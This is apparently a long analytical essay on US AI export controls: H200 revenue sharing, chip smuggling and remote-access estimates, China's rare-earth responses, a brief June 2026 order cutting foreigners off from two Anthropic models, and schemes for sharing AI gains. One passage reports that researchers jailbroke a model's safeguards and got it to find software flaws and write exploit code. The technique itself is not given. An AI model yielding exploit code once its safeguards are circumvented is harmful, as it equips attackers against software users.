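The Treasury collects $25, of which $20.50 comes from American shareholders and $4.50 from foreigners. Nvidia could pass the whole charge on to Chinese buyers by raising its price to about $133, but some of them would then switch to Chinese chips. It would probably raise the price part of the way and absorb the rest of the charge.

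Unlike the taxes on foreign investors proposed in Congress, the charge reaches foreign shareholders' profits without anyone having to identify them, and it gives them no more reason than Americans to sell their shares. But it works only while the chip earns a large rent. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang told the House it would be very difficult to make a profit at 50%. With margins like those in the example, which are close to Nvidia's average, the sale would still cover the cost of making the chip after the charge, so his claim may have been partly a bargaining position.

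Sales of H200 chips to China have brought in little money so far. The Commerce Department approved the sale of more than 879,000 AI chips to China out of 3.4 million requested, and nearly 580,000 of those approved were H200s, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). In the quarter to 26 July 2026, H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89bn in data-centre revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. That is at most $890m, so the government's 25% share came to no more than about $220m. Nvidia meanwhile wrote off $400m of unsold H200s.

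### How many chips got through anyway

For years Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of chip smuggling. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

Researchers count smuggled chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines a chip's H100-equivalent as its peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. China also had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips therefore made up about 19% of its total under the low estimate, 35% under the middle estimate and 57% under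 the high estimate.

One estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China, by the research group Epoch AI, starts with publicly alleged cases, which total nearly 300,000 units. Epoch AI discounted this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled the result up, guessing that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The estimate depends heavily on that guess. If 130,000 of the alleged units reached China, for example, the true total would be 520,000 if a quarter of smuggling comes to light, 1.3 million if a tenth does, and about 160,000 if four-fifths does.

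The second approach multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by a guess at how many chips each sells in a year, and gave a middle estimate of 700,000. The two results are close, and ChinaTalk and CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, reached figures in the same range. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI adapted part of its method from CNAS.

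Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8bn of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6bn of server exports to China. At the prices in the largest criminal case, the $3.2bn gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Two countries' records of their trade often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods travelling through a third port, so the gap is evidence of smuggling but not proof.

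*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a later, higher estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

The price of smuggled chips is another sign of how well the controls work. According to Epoch AI, they sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a premium of 50% to 100%. Smugglers of British cotton machinery charged an average premium of 25% in 1841, so the American controls look considerably tighter, though far from tight enough to stop the trade. Smugglers break even at a 50% premium if they lose one load in three, and at a 100% premium if they lose half.

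Nvidia receives its ordinary price for a smuggled chip, because somebody buys it legally first. Middlemen keep the premium that Chinese buyers pay. If 660,000 H100-equivalents cost about $12bn from the manufacturer, that premium was perhaps $6bn to $12bn. One economic argument for licensed sales with a government cut is that they would turn part of the middlemen's income into American revenue. The argument fails if the extra chips are worth more to a rival than the United States earns from them.

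### Renting chips outside China

For most of the past four years, a Chinese company could legally rent remote access to Nvidia's best chips in a data centre abroad, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reported that iFlytek, a blacklisted Chinese speech-recognition firm, had used rented A100s soon after the first rules. By 2026 remote access had become the easiest way around the controls, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*.

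Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reports collected in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). That is nearly three times the cap that the three-tier rule would have set for a whole country in the middle tier. Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips in an audit, though it later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably provide almost half of China's AI computing.

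On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules that had let Chinese companies legally rent advanced chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million points of processing performance. That threshold equals about 760 H100s, at 15,824 points each, or roughly a third of the number of chips DeepSeek used to train the model behind R1. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts buyers whose parent company is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, says it wants to stop companies from using rented computers to get around limits on chip shipments (BIS, 2026).

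Washington has more control over chips than it had over dollars in the 1960s, when it could not stop a London bank from lending them to an Italian manufacturer. Its rules apply to American-designed chips wherever they are and whoever owns them, even inside foreign equipment. The rules also put foreign operators at a disadvantage. A Malaysian data-centre company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same country can import without one, so some of the business will probably move to American firms. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a deal in which the government would deliberately channel Chinese demand through large American cloud companies, which would collect the economic rent.

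### Rare earths and the truce

China first responded in August 2023, when it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. After the American rules of December 2024, it quickly restricted exports of critical minerals to American military users, according to The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024).

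China's hold on rare earths gave it more leverage, because motors, missiles and cars all contain magnets made from these metals. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of them. It was responding to Trump's tariffs, not to chip controls, but the move showed that restricting rare earths could disrupt American industry. Within weeks Ford shut a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get magnets.

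The October 2025 round was more directly about export controls. On 29 September the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later China announced that it would require export licenses for more rare earths and for some foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese material. The second requirement resembled the American rule on chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. On 30 October he and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, and each side suspended its latest measures for a year.

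China got the longer blacklist suspended, but the limits on chips stayed. Less than six weeks later, Trump approved sales of the H200 to China. The truce may have been part of the reason, though he presented the decision as good business. Retaliation probably also made Washington more cautious. A month after the agreed year ended, Rhodium Group expected concern about Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from committing fully to either selling chips or blocking their sale.

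Like any export controls, China's controls on rare earths give customers a reason to pay for alternatives. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth miner, and to guarantee a minimum price for its products. New mines and refineries take years to build, so China keeps its leverage for now.

### Refusing the chips on offer

When Washington allowed sales to resume, Beijing discouraged companies from buying. In mid-2025 China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Chinese officials first blocked imports of the H200, then allowed them case by case. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, called the quantity shipped "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).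 ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Washington had allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most must be kept outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered the mainland by November, or 7% of the number licensed.

The refusal deprives Chinese labs of computing power, and it protects the market of Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. The state also funds the industry directly through its third national chip fund, set up in May 2024 with 344bn yuan (about $47bn). Chinese makers supplied 41% of the country's AI server chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55%, according to Mills (2026), *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*.

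In late 2024 it emerged that TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had made large numbers of the processors in Huawei's AI chips. TSMC had believed they were for another customer. Chinese factories can also produce advanced chips, as Huawei showed in September 2023 with a phone whose processor was made by SMIC, a Shanghai manufacturer. But Dutch and Japanese limits on exports of chipmaking equipment make such chips slow and expensive to produce.

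The controls have clearly hurt Nvidia, but the size of its losses is hard to measure. It took a $4.5bn charge in 2025 when the H20 ban left it with stock it could not sell, and Huang estimates that the Chinese market it has left is worth about $100bn a year. Yet in August he also said that the company would grow much faster without supply constraints. If Nvidia can sell nearly every chip it can get made, most chips kept from China go to other customers, and its true loss is much smaller than $100bn a year. That loss would grow if the shortage ended.

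### Did the controls preserve a lead?

Chinese labs have said that they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much computing power, and he gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking them within three to five years. In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost overseas chips entirely. Such statements can also serve as excuses or appeals for government help, but they are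 consistent with one another.

The gap in model capabilities is smaller than the gap in hardware. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In late 2026 they were still some months behind. A seven-month lag is now a larger difference in capability than it was in 2023, because models improve faster. These figures don't show what the controls achieved, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Chinese labs were already behind before October 2022.

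Rhodium Group describes the two sides of the dispute. Anthropic and many security-minded officials believe AI systems will soon do much of the work of building their successors, so the United States has a short time to use its advantage in computing. They add that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows too. Huang and his allies expect AI to advance more gradually. They argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

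Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030 under each policy, counting what those firms rent.

| American advantage in 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips and renting through American clouds | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement and no more H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

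Strict enforcement looks better in both columns. But if strictness makes Chinese output grow quickly, the real choice is between strict enforcement with fast Chinese growth and looser enforcement with slow growth. The American advantage is five times in both cases, so the United States would have given up its sales without gaining any advantage. The dispute is therefore largely about what makes China's chip industry grow.

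Controls on finished chips give Chinese makers more customers, while controls on equipment limit how much they can produce. If Huawei and its rivals can already sell everything they make, losing Nvidia as a competitor gives them higher prices and money to invest, but few extra chips for now. If they have unsold stock, losing that competitor could also increase their sales. Buyers pay 1.5 to 2 times the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips. That premium would fall if Chinese chips became good substitutes, but it could also fall because more chips were being smuggled in.

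After February 2027, the rule on remote access will provide another test of how much the controls slow Chinese AI. If Chinese labs that rented chips abroad fall behind those with plenty of chips at home, a shortage of computing power was holding Chinese AI back. If both groups keep pace with American companies, the controls mattered less than their supporters think, unless the labs have found another way to get the chips.

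Beijing's response to the H200 already counts somewhat against Huang's side, because China turned down most of the chips that would have made it more dependent on American suppliers. But by then Washington had banned the H20 and reversed itself within three months, and a buyer who fears another ban has good reason to buy a worse chip from a domestic supplier. China might have responded differently in 2021, when Nvidia's position there was secure and nobody had yet cut off the supply.

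## The June 2026 order cutting foreigners off from two AI models

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI had dealt mainly with chips, and foreigners in most countries could freely use American models. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. The department lifted the order eighteen days later.

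### How the order worked

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to find flaws in software before attackers do.

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21pm on a Friday. It covered foreigners both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans. Its other models stayed on. Nearly 80% of Claude's consumer use had been outside the United States the year before.

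A report by Amazon researchers triggered the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got round its safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If that is right, China already had the capabilities described in the Amazon report, so the order did not keep them from it.

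Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, which addresses only part of the government's worry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic says the model finds and exploits flaws better than any other.

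The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the department control emerging technologies. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts pointed out that AI companies seldom export a model. Their customers send questions to a server, and the export rules do not cover remote access. The department told one company in a private letter that it needed a licence, a method it had used fairly often for chips, according to Just Security. Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published a letter asking whether the department had skipped a required public notice. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls, told Congress in July that such letters, unlike licences, do not need review by other departments.

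### What Anthropic gave in return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to named organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic describes these organisations as American. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

| Date in 2026 | Americans | Foreigners |
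|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations get a preview of Mythos | None on the first list |
| 2 June | Early users keep the preview | Organisations in more than 15 countries join them |
| 9 June | Fable 5 for all, Mythos 5 for chosen partners | Fable 5 for most, Mythos 5 for chosen partners |
| 12 June | Neither new model | Neither new model |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Neither new model |
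| 1 July | Fable 5 for all, Mythos 5 for listed organisations | Fable 5, with Mythos 5 still under discussion |

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

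Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. The government gained information, influence and some computing time. It did not ask for a share of the revenue, although it had done so when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

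### Security, a feud, or money?

None of the motives that officials and reporters have suggested is economic. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the jailbreak with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this, but told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call".

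Another possible explanation is a political feud, as Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had more to do with Anthropic than with foreigners. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. But a week after the order, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). The government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6 that month, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic.

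The order would have made little sense as a way of hoarding gains, because it cut an American company's foreign earnings and brought in nothing to replace them. The direct loss was modest because the order lasted only eighteen days. Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $47bn a year, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026), or about $2.3bn over that period, and most of that came from models that stayed available. The order is therefore weak evidence that Washington wants to keep AI profits at home, but much better evidence of how quickly an American government can cut foreigners off and what they do next.

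Americans objected quickly because they had lost access to the models too. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. By contrast, British machine makers spent decades fighting an export ban that did not cut off their customers at home. If Anthropic had been able to check users' citizenship, Americans would have kept their access and might have stayed quiet. The company would still have lost some of its own engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading labs are foreign-born, though some of them are now American citizens.

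### American firms first

The limited releases before and after the order come closer to a ring-fence. In April Anthropic gave about 50 organisations a preview of Mythos. The first list contained no foreign firms or governments, according to Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. When Anthropic said it wanted to add more users, Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May a handful of American firms had been using the world's most capable model for two months. OpenAI also released its own cybersecurity model, Daybreak, to a limited group.

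Foreign organisations gained access to Mythos on 2 June, when Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026).

Leicht identifies three pressures on American companies and officials to favour American buyers. Rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, so a company may sell only to buyers it trusts. Criminals and hostile states can misuse a model, which is a reason to supply only known customers. Computing power is scarce, and when a company cannot serve everyone, its government may want it to serve Americans first.

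Nationality is a crude way to judge who might copy or misuse a model. A Japanese bank is no more likely than an American one to steal a model or attack a power grid, and a company can vet both. Only the shortage of computing power makes American and foreign buyers compete directly. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth $12 to a foreign bank and $8 to an American one, and each would pay that much. Reserving the hour for the American bank costs the AI company $4. The United States gains from the rule only if the American bank's use brings more than $4 of benefit to other Americans, for example by making a payment system harder to hack.

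Leicht thinks a lasting two-month delay could matter a great deal where AI systems compete directly, as in cyberattack and defence or financial trading, because even a very good model falls short if the opponent has a better one. In other work, a firm could wait. So far, he notes, American firms have reportedly used their head start to protect themselves, and there is little sign that they used it to win business from foreign competitors.

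These arrangements may last longer than the June order did. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme in which AI developers offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Kessler made the scheme sound less voluntary when he told Congress that the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if companies did not follow it. Thomas and colleagues report that critics called the administration's choice of which firms to trust unfair and opaque.

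### What other governments did

European officials protested but did not threaten retaliation. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said emergency measures of this kind should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (AFP, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order*). The Commission had used almost the same words about the chip rule of January 2025.

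Virkkunen also urged swift adoption of a package of laws that the Commission had published nine days before the order. The package would favour European companies in the most sensitive public contracts for cloud computing and AI, and rank cloud and AI services on a four-level scale of sovereignty, according to DigiconAsia. The order helped the package's supporters, but the European Parliament and member states still have to agree on the text, and many provisions will take effect only after Trump has left office, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*.

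The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June. President Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, though he welcomed Washington's admission that such models could be dangerous (Newsday, 2026). He also warned that nobody would buy American models that could vanish overnight. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, although Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", either countries or companies, access to advanced American models (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

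On 2 June, Japan's finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, announced that the Japanese government and several banks would get access to Mythos under an agreement with the US Treasury (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 2026). Ten days later, the order shut them out of the new version.

India sought access to American AI models while trying to depend on them less. Prime Minister Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access at the G7 summit. The government also asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, the Free Press Journal reported. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, said it could not wait for Mythos and was testing critical code with other models that were 60% to 70% as capable (Gupta, 2026, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*). He did not say how he measured their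 capability.

Gupta also reported in July that Washington was still restricting Mythos 5 in India. Lutnick had formally withdrawn the controls on both models by then, but Anthropic was still working out with the government which foreign partners could have Mythos 5, so Indian officials had no access even without the formal controls.

### Should others build their own?

Leicht thinks that countries without leading AI companies have more to fear from their own response than from delayed access. Governments in large parts of Europe and East Asia already have to favour domestic models when they buy AI, he writes. If these rules spread to private firms, those firms will pay more for worse tools and lose customers to foreign competitors that use the best ones. They will then ask for protection, and each new barrier will make the next industry less competitive. Japan and South Korea once protected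 young industries and later opened up successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. Leicht doubts that ageing European countries can do the same while American AI advances quickly.

Ren Ito, a former Japanese diplomat who co-founded the Tokyo company Sakana AI, also advises against building national champions, but for nearly the opposite reason. In *Access, not ownership, key to AI sovereignty outside US*, Ito (2026) argues that leads in AI vanish within months, so a country should be able to switch among many models and judge for itself which are good. Losing access to any one of them would then do little harm. He has a commercial interest in this view, since Sakana advertises its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

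Which side is right depends on how much worse the second-best model is. Ito's strategy works if several suppliers in different countries keep their models close to the best. If American companies pull well ahead, switching among the others offers little protection, as Krishnan's estimate for cybersecurity already suggests.

### Open models and the routing figures

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model, built on Alibaba's Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that these releases, and Sakana's, were responses to the order. That can be true only of the timing and the advertising, because a model like GLM-5.2 cannot be trained and tested overnight, so Z.ai must have had it almost ready. The order gave these developers a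 selling point, and even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised its customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that Chinese open-weight models carry most of the traffic on OpenRouter, the routing service, but their figure of roughly 61% is a share of the top models' traffic only. If the top models handled 70% of all traffic, for example, and Chinese models had none of the rest, the Chinese share of all traffic would be about 43%.

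A share of traffic also differs from a share of spending. Suppose the Chinese models cost a tenth as much for the same amount of text. Of every 100 units of text, the 61 from Chinese models would cost 6.1 and the other 39 would cost 39, so Chinese models would receive about 14% of the money. OpenRouter mostly serves developers who want to compare or combine models. Its figures exclude people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, companies that buy directly from the labs or through a large cloud provider, and anyone who runs a downloaded Chinese model on their own machines, as Z.ai was encouraging people to do. The figures may therefore overstate Chinese companies' share of revenue while missing some use of their models.

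The 61% figure cannot measure a reaction to the order, because Graylin and Rosenwasser published it on 1 July and most of the rise from less than 2% in late 2024 came before June.

### Did customers stay away?

It is unclear how many foreign customers left for good. Gupta reports that Indian companies were increasingly evaluating GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which are cheaper and can run on computers in India, but does not say how many had switched. India is Anthropic's second-largest market by consumption, according to industry estimates. Experts told Gupta that companies that switch are unlikely to return quickly, since they would have to test the model, train staff and get regulators' approval again. The same requirements discourage companies from leaving, especially over an eighteen-day interruption during which Anthropic's older models still worked.

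Investors did not seem to expect a lasting loss. Anthropic was worth almost $1tn in June and $1.5tn when it went public in November. But that rise reflects hopes for the whole AI market, and a company's revenue can grow quickly while its share of foreign customers falls. A comparison of Anthropic's monthly sales abroad and at home, before and after June, would be better evidence.

The length of a delay probably matters less to foreign buyers than whether they can count on access. The best Chinese models have typically been more than two months behind, so a firm that expects an American model two months late has little reason to choose a Chinese one unless it cares more about price than quality. But a firm that fears losing the American model overnight has a reason to keep a Chinese one in reserve, even if it seldom uses it. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates already hedge in this way.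 Both have built national models on Qwen, and state funds from both countries have invested in American AI labs.

The reserve could become outdated, because China may also limit what its companies release. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are already retreating from open models, though DeepSeek and MiniMax reportedly registered in October to keep publishing theirs. A company that has downloaded GLM-5.2 can keep running it whatever the Chinese or US government decides, but without new releases it would be stuck with a model from June 2026.

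## What fences do to plans for sharing the gains

Singapore and the United Arab Emirates can hedge between American and Chinese AI because they are rich. Most countries that build no frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) are poorer, so they would depend more on benefit-sharing, meaning arrangements that pass some of the gains from AI to countries that do not build it.

### How far behind poorer countries could fall

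*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026), a technical note for the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, models what low- and middle-income countries would lose from a delay in using AI. The model covers 5.4 billion people and leaves out China, which it treats as part of the frontier.

In the model, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. Suppose a worker processes an insurance claim for $4 in a rich country and $1 in a poor one. A machine also costs $4 per claim in the rich country, so firms there are about to switch. In the poor country it costs $10 per claim, because credit and electricity are expensive and engineers are scarce. Firms there won't switch until the machine's cost falls to about $1. If the cost halves every three years, that takes about ten years, the delay Latham-Proença assumes.

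Historical data give some support for that figure. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies spread across 139 countries. Latham-Proença reads their data as showing that slow adopters got the internet about six years after fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Poorer countries also used new technologies less once they had them, so Latham-Proença adds a few years.

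The central scenario has growth at the frontier rising from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years, as machines take over every task that people now do. Poorer countries get the same extra 16 points of growth ten years late. The cost of the delay follows from one formula:

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(extra growth × years of delay)

With these numbers the ratio is e^1.6, or 4.95, so after 25 years people in poorer countries would have about a fifth of the income they would have had without the delay. If machines took over only half of the tasks, frontier growth would reach 7.7% and people in poorer countries would have about 57% of what they would have had without the delay.

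The 18% is an assumption borrowed from another economic model, and Latham-Proença calls the headline estimate "too fragile for a literal bet". The formula is still useful for comparing fences. If an export control doubled the price of AI machinery in poorer countries, as the premium on smuggled chips has sometimes done in China, costs would have to halve once more, which would add three years to the delay and cut final income by a further 38%. A two-month wait for each new model, like the one foreigners had for Mythos, would cut final income by less than 3% if it delayed the use of AI by the same two months.

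Poorer countries might close the gap later by growing faster than the countries at the frontier. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy freely, because machines have owners and prices. A leader that stopped its technology from spreading would prevent this kind of catch-up.

### When AI income goes abroad

Latham-Proença's model leaves out trade, flows of capital and the ownership of AI. Even if the extra growth arrives, foreigners may own much of the income it produces. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* includes foreign ownership in its equation for a country's disposable income. Without taxes, the equation comes to this:

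residents' income = wages + residents' share of income from capital + residents' share of income from AI

Suppose foreigners own 10% of a country's capital and 90% of the AI it uses. AI then raises output by half but reduces wages.

| | Output | Wages | Income from capital | Income from AI | Residents' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 92 |
| After | 150 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 103.5 |
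| After, with a 20% tax on AI revenue | 150 | 45 | 60 | 45 | 111.6 |

Output rises by 50%, but residents' income rises by only 12.5%. The tax raises 9, and foreign owners pay 8.1 of it if they do not raise their prices. According to the paper, foreign ownership may make incomes within the country more equal, because some of the biggest winners live abroad, but it leaves the country poorer overall.

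According to the paper, a tax on AI services, such as a token tax, will probably lose its effect eventually. Developers can copy software onto any suitable hardware, so once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots become the scarce input and nearly all income goes to their owners. A government would then have to tax the machines, which is much easier if they are on its territory.

### Six ways to share

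The table sets six ways of sharing the gains against the kinds of fence a leader might build.

| Way to share | Who must agree | Export control | Outflow control | Inflow control or tax on foreign owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access to models | AI company and leader's government | Ends access, except to models already downloaded | No effect | No effect |
| Allotted computing power | Leader's government | Ends it | Can stop the leader's firms from building data centres abroad | Little effect |
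| Taxes where people use AI | User country alone | Leaves little to tax | No effect | No effect |
| Firms' pledges to give away profits | AI company | Shrinks the profits | Can block gifts abroad | Little effect |
| Shares held by foreign public funds | Sellers and leader's government | Shrinks the profits | Can trap dividends and sale proceeds | Blocks purchases or takes part of the return |
| A global fund | Countries or firms that pay in | Shrinks contributions | Can block contributions | Matters only if the fund buys shares |

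An export control damages all six. The fences around money do less harm to the sharing of AI itself.

Open access is the most generous scheme already in operation, since anyone can download AI models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen for free. It would remove only part of the disadvantage in Latham-Proença's model, however, because free AI models do not make credit, electricity or robots cheaper.

No government guarantees other countries an allotment of computing power. The American chip rule of January 2025 came closest, but it set a maximum for each middle-tier country, and the countries would have had to buy the chips.

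### Taxing AI where people use it

A country that uses the leader's AI can tax it without the leader's permission, but the usual tax on profits rarely works. Under most bilateral tax treaties, a government can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a physical presence in the country. Saadoun (2026), in *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, gives the example of Facebook, which has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there. A digital services tax avoids this problem because it applies to revenue instead of profits.

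More than a dozen countries have digital services taxes, according to Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026). These taxes are the only scheme in the table that raises money for a user country by law, but most were designed for search engines, social networks and online shops.

The European Union's new proposal has the same limitation. On 21 November 2026 António Costa, the president of the European Council, included a 3% digital services tax in his plan for the EU's next long-term budget. The tax would cover revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of user data, and would raise about €5.9bn a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services*. That implies about €197bn of taxable revenue. The tax would not cover chatbot subscriptions or companies' payments for AI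 models, so an AI firm would owe it mainly on any advertising it sold. The money would go into the EU's own budget.

A new EU-wide tax of this kind needs the agreement of all member states, and they failed to agree on a similar one that the European Commission proposed in 2018. France supports the new tax and Germany is open to it, but Ireland and Malta oppose it and Sweden objects to new EU-wide taxes on principle, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning': EU leaders call Trump's bluff* (2026), a summary of reporting by Politico. Member states had not reached an agreement when the article appeared on 27 November.

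The United States is the other obstacle. On 26 June President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American companies. He said the tariff would override existing trade deals and take effect immediately, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*.

Such a threat can deter a small country even if the United States probably won't carry it out. Suppose a country's residents spend $2bn a year on American AI, and it exports $20bn of goods a year to the United States. A 3% tax on the AI raises $60m a year. If a 100% tariff halved the exports, and the country lost 20 cents of income for every dollar of lost exports, it would lose $2bn a year. So the tax is worth imposing only if the chance of the tariff is below 3%. Canada had already dropped its tax under American pressure in 2025.

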